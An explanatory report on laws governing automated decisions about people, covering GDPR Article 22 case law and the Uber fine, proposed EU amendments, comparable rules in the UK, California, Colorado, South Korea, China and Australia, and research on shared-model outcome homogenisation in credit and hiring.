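A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. In SCHUFA, the German government pointed to a provision on credit scoring in the federal data protection act. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the provision was compatible with EU law, and the Court of Justice left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide. If the provision was incompatible, SCHUFA would have no legal basis for its scoring under this exception.

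Consent must be explicit, and the person must be free to refuse it. A box that applicants must tick to get any answer is unlikely to qualify. A lender that relies on consent therefore needs, in practice, to offer a decision by a human to people who refuse. This is the closest Article 22 comes to an opt-out, and a deployer can avoid it by relying on another exception.

Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin. Even under an exception, an automated decision may not rely on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards. These limits would have been little help to the Finnish loan applicant, because gender and age aren't on the list of sensitive data and his mother tongue would count only if it revealed his ethnic origin.

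### Human intervention and an explanation

A deployer that uses the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. The article doesn't set a deadline for these steps, require a second person to hear the challenge, or guarantee a different result.

People can't easily contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Article 22 doesn't mention explanations, but Article 15 gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. CK, the customer who was denied a phone contract, relied on Article 15. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her this information, and a court confirmed that the company had not given her enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so because it thought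 the company had already told her enough.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that CK could require an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a company could tell an applicant that she would have passed with two fewer missed payments. This helps someone who wants to correct an error or reapply, but it doesn't show whether the model treats a whole group unfairly.

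The Court also ruled that a company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law may not rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. A company can therefore no longer decide the question itself by claiming secrecy, which is how SCHUFA had kept OQ from learning its weights.

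### The €825 million fine on Uber

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far began with a complaint in France. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 the authority announced a fine of €824,990,000, for incidents between 2018 and 2022.

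The authority found that Uber's software had temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud. It had also deactivated accounts over low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. According to CNIL, these decisions met two of Article 22's conditions. No human took part in them, and their effects were significant because a driver with a blocked account can't accept rides or earn money from them. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about its automated decisions.

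Uber disputes important parts of the Dutch regulator's decision. According to Sterling's Reuters article, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated across Europe for low ratings in 2021.

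The count of 126 drivers covers one year out of five and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it is a poor measure of how many people the violations affected. Dividing the fine by that count, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, is therefore a misleading way to judge its size. The authority based the amount on a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025, and a fine has to be large to deter a company of that size. A court could still find this one too high. Sterling notes that headline fines on technology companies often shrink or disappear after years of appeals.

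The dispute over permanent deactivations is about whether humans really made those decisions, and Uber's records should help to resolve it. If humans did, the argument will shift to whether a brief temporary suspension affects a driver significantly. For a full-time driver, it could well do so. A driver who earns €120 a day would lose €480 in a four-day suspension, possibly in the week the rent is due.

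By October, Uber had stopped the violations and appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The courts have not yet made a final decision. A driver who lost his account in 2018 has waited eight years and receives nothing from the fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers, is preparing a class action for compensation.

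The drivers in these cases wanted to stay on Uber and complained that software had removed them. Article 22 can help with that, but it covers only exit from automated decision-making, not exit from the deployer. It doesn't release a driver from a contract, transfer his ratings to a competitor or require the competitor to accept him.

### One refused loan

Suppose a nurse, Marta, applies online for a €6,000 car loan. The lender refuses everyone whose credit agency score is below 600. Hers is 585, mainly because she worked abroad for six years and the agency has little data on her. The refusal arrives within seconds, signed "your lending team".

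The refusal is a decision, and so is the agency's score, because the lender's cut-off gives it decisive weight. Nobody read Marta's application, despite the signature. The effects are significant, since the GDPR uses the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The lender therefore needs an exception. No law authorises its system, and her only consent was ticking a compulsory box at the end of the form, so the lender has to argue that automation was necessary for the contract. It can point to its 20,000 applications a month and its promise of instant answers. But the guidelines interpret necessity narrowly, and the lender employs loan officers who assess larger loans by hand, so the argument is difficult.

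If the lender wins that argument, Marta can ask for a loan officer, show her employment contract and contest the refusal. If it loses, the refusal was unlawful, and she can complain to the data protection authority or sue for any damage. Either way, the lender will probably have an officer look at her application again, but the officer may still refuse it, because neither outcome entitles her to the €6,000.

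The difference is much greater for the lender. Suppose it refuses 8,000 applicants a month and a proper human assessment takes 20 minutes. If the exception applies and 2% of those refused ask for a human, officers have to assess 160 cases, which takes about 53 hours. If it doesn't apply, they have to assess all 8,000, which takes nearly 2,700 hours, or the work of roughly 19 full-time employees. Such a lender has a strong financial interest in how courts read "necessary".

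The answers also change with the lender's procedure:

| How the lender decides | Is the lender's refusal solely automated? | Is the agency's score a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses everyone below 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A clerk confirms each refusal but cannot change it | Yes | Yes |
| An officer assesses the whole file and often approves people below 600 | No | Probably not |
| An officer assesses the whole file but almost never approves anyone below 600 | Arguable | Probably yes |

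The last row is the hardest to judge because the officer may have real authority and find the score convincing, or she may have learned that her manager dislikes exceptions. Marta can't tell which, and a regulator would need the lender's figures to find out.

### The proposal to rewrite the article

The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would help Marta's lender. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. That wording would replace Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed only in the three existing exceptional cases. The contract exception would apply even if a human could have made the decision.

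EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the Commission's proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Logically, a rule that allows automated decisions in only three cases still forbids them in all others. Removing the word "right" might weaken the article in court, but the change to the contract exception is more important. At present, a lender has to show that automating the decision is necessary. Under the Commission's wording, it would only have to show that the decision itself is necessary, which any lender could do because it has to decide whether to lend.

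The Commission presented this as a clarification that would give deployers more legal certainty. Under its explanatory text, they would be expected to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated systems, but would no longer include a human decision in the comparison. The lender could give all 8,000 refused applicants an automated answer and provide officers only for those who ask, so the ban would work much more like a right to object.

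The Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the change in its draft of February 2026. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the removal. In April, the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) described a new draft that restored an amendment to Article 22 in a milder form. The new draft kept the prohibition and the right, and left the three exceptions as they are in the GDPR. The statement that a contract can justify automation even where a human could decide moved to recital 38, part of the explanatory preamble. A May draft from the Council of the European Union (2026) took the same approach.

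Moving the statement to a recital weakens it, because a recital can't override the article. But courts use recitals to interpret unclear words, and "necessary" is unclear. Marta's lender would certainly cite recital 38 and might win.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* summarizes the sections on personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22. The May draft therefore indicates the Council's likely position on the article, and the exact wording is in the mandate itself, Council document 14756/26. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, as Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

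Parliament has not adopted a position. In June, a joint draft report by its civil liberties and industry committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. Rudl reported in October that Parliament expected to settle its position in February 2027. That date now looks doubtful because the talks have paused after a split within the EPP, Parliament's largest group, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' organisation. Parliament and the Council can start negotiating only once Parliament has a position, and the current Article 22 continues to apply until those negotiations produce a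 new law.

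## Choosing between a ban, an opt-out and an appeal

Article 22 combines a ban on some automated decisions with a right to contest many of those it allows. Other legislatures have adopted parts of it. The UK now lets software make most decisions, as long as people can ask for a human afterwards. California lets people refuse in advance, with a large exception, and Colorado gives them a review after a bad result. For dismissals and blocked accounts, some newer laws require a human to act even if nobody asks.

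Suppose a warehouse's software marks Dana, who packs orders, for dismissal because her scanner was idle for 47 minutes. The scanner was broken, but the software has no record of that. The table shows what each law would give her, assuming it covers her employer. The EU platform directive would protect her only if she worked through a digital platform such as a delivery app, and the US credit rules only if she had applied for a loan.

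| Law | Applies from | Before the decision | When she hears of it | If she objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | 5 February 2026 | A mention in the privacy notice | Information about the decision | Human intervention and a chance to contest |
| California privacy regulations | 1 January 2027 | Notice, and an opt-out unless the employer offers an appeal | Nothing further | An explanation, and a human appeal if the employer chose to offer one |
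| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Notice | An account of the software's role within 30 days | Correction of wrong data, and human review if "commercially reasonable" |
| California SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | A human must corroborate the software's output | Written notice | A description of her own data and a person to contact |
| EU Directive 2024/2831 | 2 December 2026 (deadline for national laws) | A human must decide | Written reasons | A review, with a reply within two weeks |
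| EU AI Act, Articles 26(11) and 86 | 2 December 2027 for Article 26 | Notice that the employer uses high-risk AI | Nothing further | An explanation |
| US credit notices | In force since the 1970s | Nothing | Specific reasons, or notice of a right to them | No human review |
| South Korea, Article 37-2 | 15 March 2024 | Published criteria | Nothing further | An explanation, and refusal with wide exceptions |
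| China, Article 24 | 1 November 2021 | A general privacy notice | Nothing further | An explanation, and refusal |
| Australia, Privacy Principle 1 | 10 December 2026 | A general description in the privacy policy | Nothing further | Nothing new |

### The UK replaces its ban with safeguards

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system that depends on safeguards. The new rules do not apply to decisions made before 5 February 2026.

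The rules still apply to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. But most deployers no longer need an exception to automate these decisions under the new text in the UK GDPR chapter *Rights of the data subject*. They must tell people about the decision, let them put their case, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. In Britain, Marta's lender could therefore automate every refusal and have its officers look only at the cases of people who ask.

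A deployer still can't automate a significant decision using sensitive data, such as health data, unless the person explicitly consents or the decision meets a strict public interest test. It also can't rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes that the government has approved in advance, such as preventing crime. Breaches can lead to fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and people can also claim compensation.

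Data protection law would now allow Dana's employer to let the software dismiss her and wait for her to object, though employment law might still make the dismissal unfair. She can use her rights only if she knows about them, but the regulator's guide for the public, the ICO's *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*, still described the old prohibition after the new rules had taken effect.

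The rights also don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. Under the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), that person must have the training and authority to change the result, and must act before it takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because they leave some decisions unreviewed. If a bank sets credit limits by software and staff look at them only when a customer complains, the decisions are still solely automated. The guidance does count an HR manager as meaningfully involved if they review data from the clocking-in system before deciding to issue a lateness warning.

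Ministers can change this standard by regulation, with Parliament's approval, and can declare that particular arrangements do or don't count as meaningful involvement. These powers could settle hard cases quickly, but they also let a government narrow the right without passing another act.

British law also contains a much weaker test of human involvement. Section 96 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* bars the intelligence services from making entirely automated decisions that significantly affect people, with exceptions for consent, contracts and legal authorisation. Since February, a decision escapes this ban if the process includes an "opportunity" for a human to accept, reject or influence it. An override button would seem to meet this test even if nobody has ever pressed it. The police face a stricter rule. They may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation,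 but a human must then meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

### California's opt-out and the appeal that can replace it

California's privacy regulations come closest to a true opt-out. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) lists access and opt-out rights among their subjects. The regulations apply to significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses that already use software to make these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to issue the required notices, according to *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. The notice must describe how the software works, how to opt out, and how the business would decide about someone who did. The last item is unusually useful because it lets people compare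 the two routes before choosing.

The main exception, as the National Law Review explains, is that a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Further exceptions cover hiring, admissions, the allocation of work and pay, if the software works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. They don't cover dismissal, so Dana's employer would have to offer an opt-out or an appeal, and could choose which.

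Most businesses will probably choose the appeal because it costs less. Suppose a landlord receives 10,000 applications a year. If 5% of applicants opt out, staff have to assess 500 applications from the beginning. If the landlord offers an appeal instead, and the software rejects 2,000 applicants and 5% of them appeal, staff have to review only 100. The appeal exception could mean that very few people get to opt out, even though the opt-out is formally the general rule.

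The exception isn't necessarily bad for applicants. Someone deciding whether to opt out has to guess how the software will treat her, and many people who opted out would have passed. A rejected applicant knows she has a reason to appeal. But she loses the chance of a decision by someone who never saw the software's answer. That chance matters most to people who know in advance that their records will mislead the software, such as a tenant whose rental history is all abroad. A legislature that wanted to protect them could require both an opt-out and an appeal, and let the applicant choose.

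The Californian rules do not cover a system with enough human involvement. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the test, which requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If Dana's manager met all three conditions, the company would owe her neither an opt-out nor an appeal. The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025 after broad criticism of an earlier draft.

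The regulations also leave out many deployers. They apply only to for-profit businesses that exceed a revenue threshold or trade in a lot of personal data, so they don't cover a benefits agency. They list lending, but California's privacy act exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers, so they probably don't apply to many ordinary loan applications. The state's privacy agency and Attorney General can seek up to $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if it was intentional, but people can't sue over a denied opt-out.

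### Colorado's two laws and its review after a bad result

Sources give conflicting dates for when Colorado's AI law takes effect. The state passed an AI act, SB 24-205, in 2024 and later postponed it to 30 June 2026. Before that date, the legislature passed SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. It repealed the 2024 provisions and put new ones in the same part of the state's statutes, according to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). On 8 June, the headline of Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) still gave the old date, though the article itself called that deadline "effectively dead". The official summary lists 14 May as the effective date, but only the rulemaking powers and a few other provisions took effect that day. The duties to decision subjects cover decisions made from 1 January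 2027.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) has a broader trigger than the UK or California rules. It covers software that "materially influences" a consequential decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law firm ZwillGen points out that human review doesn't automatically exempt a system. A deployer might still argue that the software has no material influence if the reviewer is truly independent. Dana would probably keep her rights even if a manager had looked at her idle time and agreed.

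Under Colorado's replacement AI act, an employer must notify a worker before using software to help decide whether to dismiss her. The notice can be a prominent public one. If the employer dismisses her, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. She can then ask the employer to correct inaccurate data and have a human reconsider the decision. The act does not give her an opt-out, as Wilson Sonsini's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes.

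The act defines human review strongly. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence available, have training, and not default to the software's output. A reviewer who took this seriously would ask Dana what happened on Friday and check the scanner's repair record. But the deployer has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the act doesn't define that phrase. A lender could argue that spending an hour of an officer's time on a $200 loan makes no commercial sense. The qualification could also weaken the right where people need it most, because software that wrongly refuses more people leads to more requests for review and a higher total cost.

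The act has wide exceptions. It leaves out advertising, content moderation and many decisions by health care organisations, and it treats insurers subject to a separate state regime as compliant. It also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, which is a worrying gap after MiDAS. A court may read that exclusion narrowly, though, so that it covers screening for fraud but not a later decision to stop someone's benefits.

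The Attorney General must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The first draft is dated 11 August and the public hearing 26 October, according to the Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The August draft included detailed standards for material influence and for human review, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). In the draft, the Attorney General also asked the public to choose between two tests for when the act covers a tool. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, Fisher Phillips expects the choice to determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools.

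A second draft followed on 6 October, and neither side was satisfied. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least 12 months before the rules become binding. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations called for stronger rules. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026), Kerry Thornhill argued that people need the actual grounds of a decision. Telling a job applicant that the employer considered "employment information" gives her nothing to investigate. If she learns that her record showed four months of experience against a requirement of twelve, she can check whether the record is right. Similarly, Dana could trace the problem to the broken scanner if she were told "47 idle minutes on Friday" instead of "productivity data".

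Enforcement may be the weakest part of Colorado's design. Only the Attorney General can enforce these rights, and until 2030 he must generally give a deployer 60 days to fix a violation he thinks can be fixed, unless it is knowing or repeated. According to Crenshaw, the Attorney General's department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming that one employee working two days a week could cover hiring, lending, housing and public benefits for the whole state. From 2028 the Attorney General must report each year how many cases he has brought, so the public will see whether he is using the power.

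### Decisions that need a human even if nobody asks

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, protects employees even if they would never think to appeal (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on one, a human must corroborate the decision, and the employer can't use the output if that person fails to corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee then receives written notice and can ask for a description of her own data. The act doesn't cover hiring, ordinary pay decisions or scheduling. It exempts some work under federal aviation and defence rules, and unions can waive it in a collective agreement that provides other protection against algorithmic management.

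The corroboration requirement is weak because the human reviewer can meet it with the same data that produced the software's output, instead of using performance reviews, witness interviews or other supporting information. A manager could open Dana's scanner log, see the same 47 minutes and sign. He would have confirmed the software's count, which nobody disputed, without learning why the scanner was idle. A June analysis by a California Legislature committee described a stricter version of the bill that required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation". That wording would have given the manager a much better reason to talk to Dana.

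*No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) compares the new duty with Amazon's defence of its warehouse software in 2019. A lawyer for Amazon had written that the software generated dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors, and the company replied that supervisors could override it. The power to override shows little about how often supervisors use it or what they look at when they do. An employer that wanted to show that its managers really review proposed dismissals could publish how many they reject.

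SB 947 makes weak review harder to hide. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for discipline, the employer must show that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the act. A Californian employer could lose because it has no records of what its reviewers did, as Uber did in Amsterdam. The Labor Commissioner can also order temporary relief to preserve the status quo during an investigation, which may help someone with rent due more than a fine two years later.

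The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes two hours and costs $100, an employer that considers only this penalty saves money by skipping reviews unless it expects to be penalized for more than one in five of those it skips. Prosecutors can also seek other remedies, which makes the deterrent somewhat stronger, but employees can't bring their own claims under the act. The earlier versions preserved in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) let them sue for damages and covered account "deactivation", which usually means removing a driver or courier from an app. Amendments removed both provisions and changed "worker" to "employee" in several places. The clause on the burden of proof still mentions deactivation, and lawyers for drivers may try to use that.

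EU Directive 2024/2831, on platform work, covers the people whom those amendments seem to leave out. Its rules on automated management protect self-employed couriers and drivers as well as employees. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a person's account or contract, or any decision that causes equivalent harm. Platforms must have enough staff with the competence, training and authority to overrule the software, and may not dismiss or punish them for doing that job.

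Article 11 also requires the platform to give written reasons for serious decisions and gives workers the right to a review, with a reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that isn't possible, pay adequate compensation. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how its systems affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. Data protection authorities enforce the data-related duties and can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum.

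On paper, the EU's Platform Work Directive is the most complete of these designs, because it combines a human decision with reasons and a later review. The human decision may still be nominal, since a platform with thousands of suspensions a week can give each one 30 seconds. Member states had to transpose the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier generally can't enforce it directly against a private platform and has to rely on the GDPR until the country transposes it.

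### Reasons without a human

A law can also require deployers to explain decisions, while leaving people to contest them by other means. The EU AI Act does this for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, recruitment, dismissal and access to public benefits. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is making or helping to make a decision about them. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

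These rights cover decisions that software only assists. A borrower refused by a badly informed loan officer has no claim under Article 22 of the GDPR, but she could still learn how the score affected her. Article 86 doesn't cover critical infrastructure, is subject to restrictions in EU or national law, and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act moved the main duties for these uses, including those in Article 26, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to systems that count as high-risk under the postponed rules, so people probably can't rely on it much sooner. A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. This fine doesn't cover Article 86, so penalties for breaching that article depend more on national law.

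American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days to tell an applicant that it has refused her, and must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also lets her see the report and dispute errors with the agency that produced it. Federal regulators enforce these laws, and applicants can also sue. A person suing alone under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act can win her actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

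This rule applies whenever a lender refuses an applicant, so nobody has to work out whether a human or a machine made the decision, and a lender can't avoid the rule by adding a clerk to the process. But the applicant has no right to human involvement or to a second decision. If the reason given is "insufficient length of residence", and that is true, she has nothing to correct. In Colorado she will be able to use both her state and federal rights, and a lender can satisfy the state's disclosure duty with its federal notice if that notice contains everything the state requires.

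Australia's new duty is the weakest in this group. From 10 December 2026, if an organisation covered by the Privacy Act uses computer programs to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect people, its privacy policy must describe the kinds of decisions involved and the kinds of personal information the programs use. The privacy regulator can act against a deficient policy, but the duty doesn't entitle people to an explanation of their own cases. Most small businesses are exempt, as are most records that private employers keep about their staff, so the duty would do little for Dana. Researchers and journalists may get more from it than decision subjects do, because they can compare policies across an industry.

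### Refusing a decision in South Korea and China

South Korea and China let people refuse an automated decision after learning about it. This differs from opt-outs in California, which people use before a decision is made, and from appeals, in which they ask the deployer to reconsider it.

Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act covers fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person's rights or duties. It excludes certain automated decisions by public authorities, which have their own legal basis. If someone validly refuses a decision, the deployer must stop applying it or have a human redo it, unless the deployer has a legitimate reason not to. But people cannot refuse when the deployer processes their data with consent, under a specific law or because a contract requires it. Most dealings with a bank or employer could fit one of these exceptions. People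 can still ask for an explanation, which may be the law's main use in practice. Fines for ignoring a valid request reach 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

Under Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, anyone can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major influence on their rights and interests, and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The article lists no exceptions. Regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's turnover in serious cases, and people can sue if a company rejects their request.

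However, Article 24 doesn't specify what must happen after a refusal, so a lender could honour an applicant's refusal by closing her file without a loan. A right to refuse helps people only if it comes with a duty to provide a human alternative by a deadline.

### Matching the design to the decision

A compulsory human check can catch more mistakes than an appeal system, even if its reviewers are less careful, but it requires many more reviews. In a hypothetical case, software refuses 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. Under an appeal system, 500 people appeal, including 100 of those wrongly refused, and careful reviewers correct 60 of the mistakes. Under a compulsory check, hurried reviewers look at all 10,000 refusals and catch only 15% of the mistakes, or 150.

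If each review takes 20 minutes, the appeals take about 167 hours and the compulsory checks about 3,333. The compulsory checks correct more than twice as many mistakes, but each correction takes about 22 hours of staff time, compared with less than three for appeals. If the reviewers caught only 5% of the mistakes, the compulsory checks would correct 50, fewer than the appeals did, and use 20 times as much staff time. Compulsory checks therefore make sense only if the reviewers are reasonably good or few people would appeal.

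The expense is easiest to justify for dismissals, blocked accounts and stopped benefits, because a later correction can't fully repair the harm. Dana, for example, needs someone to ask about the scanner before she loses her job. For consumer loans, a prompt appeal with specific reasons will usually be enough, though an opt-out would also help people with unusual records, such as Marta.

Legislators should be careful about making every right depend on the absence of a human. If deployers can avoid giving notice, reasons and an appeal by having a clerk spend two minutes on each case, many will do so. Colorado's trigger and the American credit rules reduce this incentive because people keep their rights whether or not a human signed off on the decision. A legislature could reserve the ban for decisions that no human meaningfully considered, and give everyone reasons and a review whenever software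 materially influenced a serious decision.

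## Checking whether people can leave: credit, hiring and online platforms

Opt-outs, appeals and compulsory checks all protect people who stay with a deployer. Someone who can easily get the same loan or job elsewhere needs that protection less. But a long list of competitors doesn't prove that she can, because they may all consult the same file on her, or she may lose too much by moving. A designer can check in three steps:

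1. Count the real alternatives. A provider counts only if it would consider this person, in time, on terms she could accept.
2. Find out which of them decide in the same way. Providers that share a model, a vendor or a data file may amount to a single alternative.
3. Estimate the switching cost, meaning the money, time, records and contacts she would lose, and compare it with the harm of staying.

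A count of alternatives should include only those open to the people most likely to want to leave. A region may have 20 car lenders, but someone who has just returned from abroad may have only four to choose from, because the others don't accept people with a short credit history.

### When five employers amount to one

Suppose 1,000 good applicants each apply to the same five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 30% of them. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given applicant is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, so about two applicants are rejected by every employer. If the employers share one model that makes the same mistakes each time, all five reject the same 300 applicants.

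| How the five employers decide | Separate models | Good applicants rejected by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Each has its own model | 5 | about 2 |
| Three share a model, two have their own | 3 | 27 |
| Four share a model, one has its own | 2 | 90 |
| All five share a model | 1 | 300 |

Every employer has a 30% error rate in every row, so an audit of any one of them would miss the difference.

This is called outcome homogenisation. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A result of 1 means the systems' failures overlap no more than chance would predict. If five employers use one model that rejects 30% of applicants, the result is 30% divided by 0.243% (0.3⁵), or about 123.

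They also tested whether shared components cause the problem. They trained sets of models on German credit records and US census data, using either the same people's records for every model or separate samples. Sharing records generally made outcomes more homogeneous but barely changed average error rates. The results for foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks) were mixed. Image classifiers built on a common foundation model were less homogeneous than classifiers trained from scratch. A shared component is a good reason to compare outcomes, but it doesn't prove that they will match.

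Commercial systems from different companies can fail on the same cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined eleven datasets, with three commercial systems for each. On one speech dataset, the three systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but all three failed on 12.9%. This comparison ignores the possibility that some recordings are harder than others.

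Later updates did little to fix the cases that every system got wrong. When one system improved, an average of only 10% of its gains were on cases that both rivals got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the possible gains. Humans can share mistakes too. On a set of skin images, dermatologists' results were more homogeneous than the models'.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Creel and Hellman imagine an employer whose software rejects graduates of one college because the few in its training data happened to be bad employees. They think this is foolish but doesn't wrong the applicants, who have no general right to a sensible hiring process. But if most employers use the same software, those graduates are shut out of a large part of the labour market, and that needs a justification. Even an accurate criterion may not justify such wide exclusion. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes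 this as a severe bottleneck, which closes many paths in life at once.

### Credit: the file follows the applicant

A rejected borrower can usually find another lender, but she will still have the same credit file. Marta, the nurse whose score of 585 was below her lender's cut-off of 600, will have the same score at every lender that buys it from the same agency.

Suppose she finds eight other lenders. Two don't lend to people on temporary contracts like hers. Four use the same score, with cut-offs of 570, 600, 600 and 620. One uses a different agency, and one looks at her bank transactions. She has three real alternatives: the lender with the 570 cut-off, the one with a different agency and the one that would see her salary arriving each month. Lenders that share a score can still make different decisions, because each chooses its own cut-off.

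These alternatives may be expensive. If the lender with the lower cut-off charges 15% interest instead of 7%, Marta pays about €1,100 more over four years on her €6,000 loan. Applications can also leave a record on a credit file. American scoring formulas usually count several car loan enquiries within a short period as one, so that people can compare offers, but not every country or type of loan has such a rule.

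Agencies do score the same person differently, which helps applicants who know which agency a lender uses. Creel and Hellman cite an estimate that 29% of American consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at the three national credit bureaus. The legal scholars who reported the figure saw it as a sign that many scores are arbitrary. They may be right, but it also means that someone who fails on one bureau's score might pass on another's. American lenders must name the bureau whose report led to a refusal, and in the EU Marta can ask where a lender got her data. She could then apply to a lender that uses a different source.

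Going to another lender doesn't help if the same mistake is in every credit file. The US Federal Trade Commission studied the credit reports of 1,001 consumers in 2012. About one in five had an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute, and about one in twenty had an error serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan. These people needed to get the error corrected at its source, which is a form of voice rather than exit. The SCHUFA judgment helps in Europe because it can make the credit agency itself answerable for the score.

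### Hiring: many employers, few vendors

Many employers buy their screening software from the same vendors, which may limit job applicants' alternatives even though there are thousands of employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from one of these vendors, pymetrics, covering 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. A model for each position then compared their play with that of current employees and either recommended them or didn't. Employers typically rejected applicants who weren't recommended.

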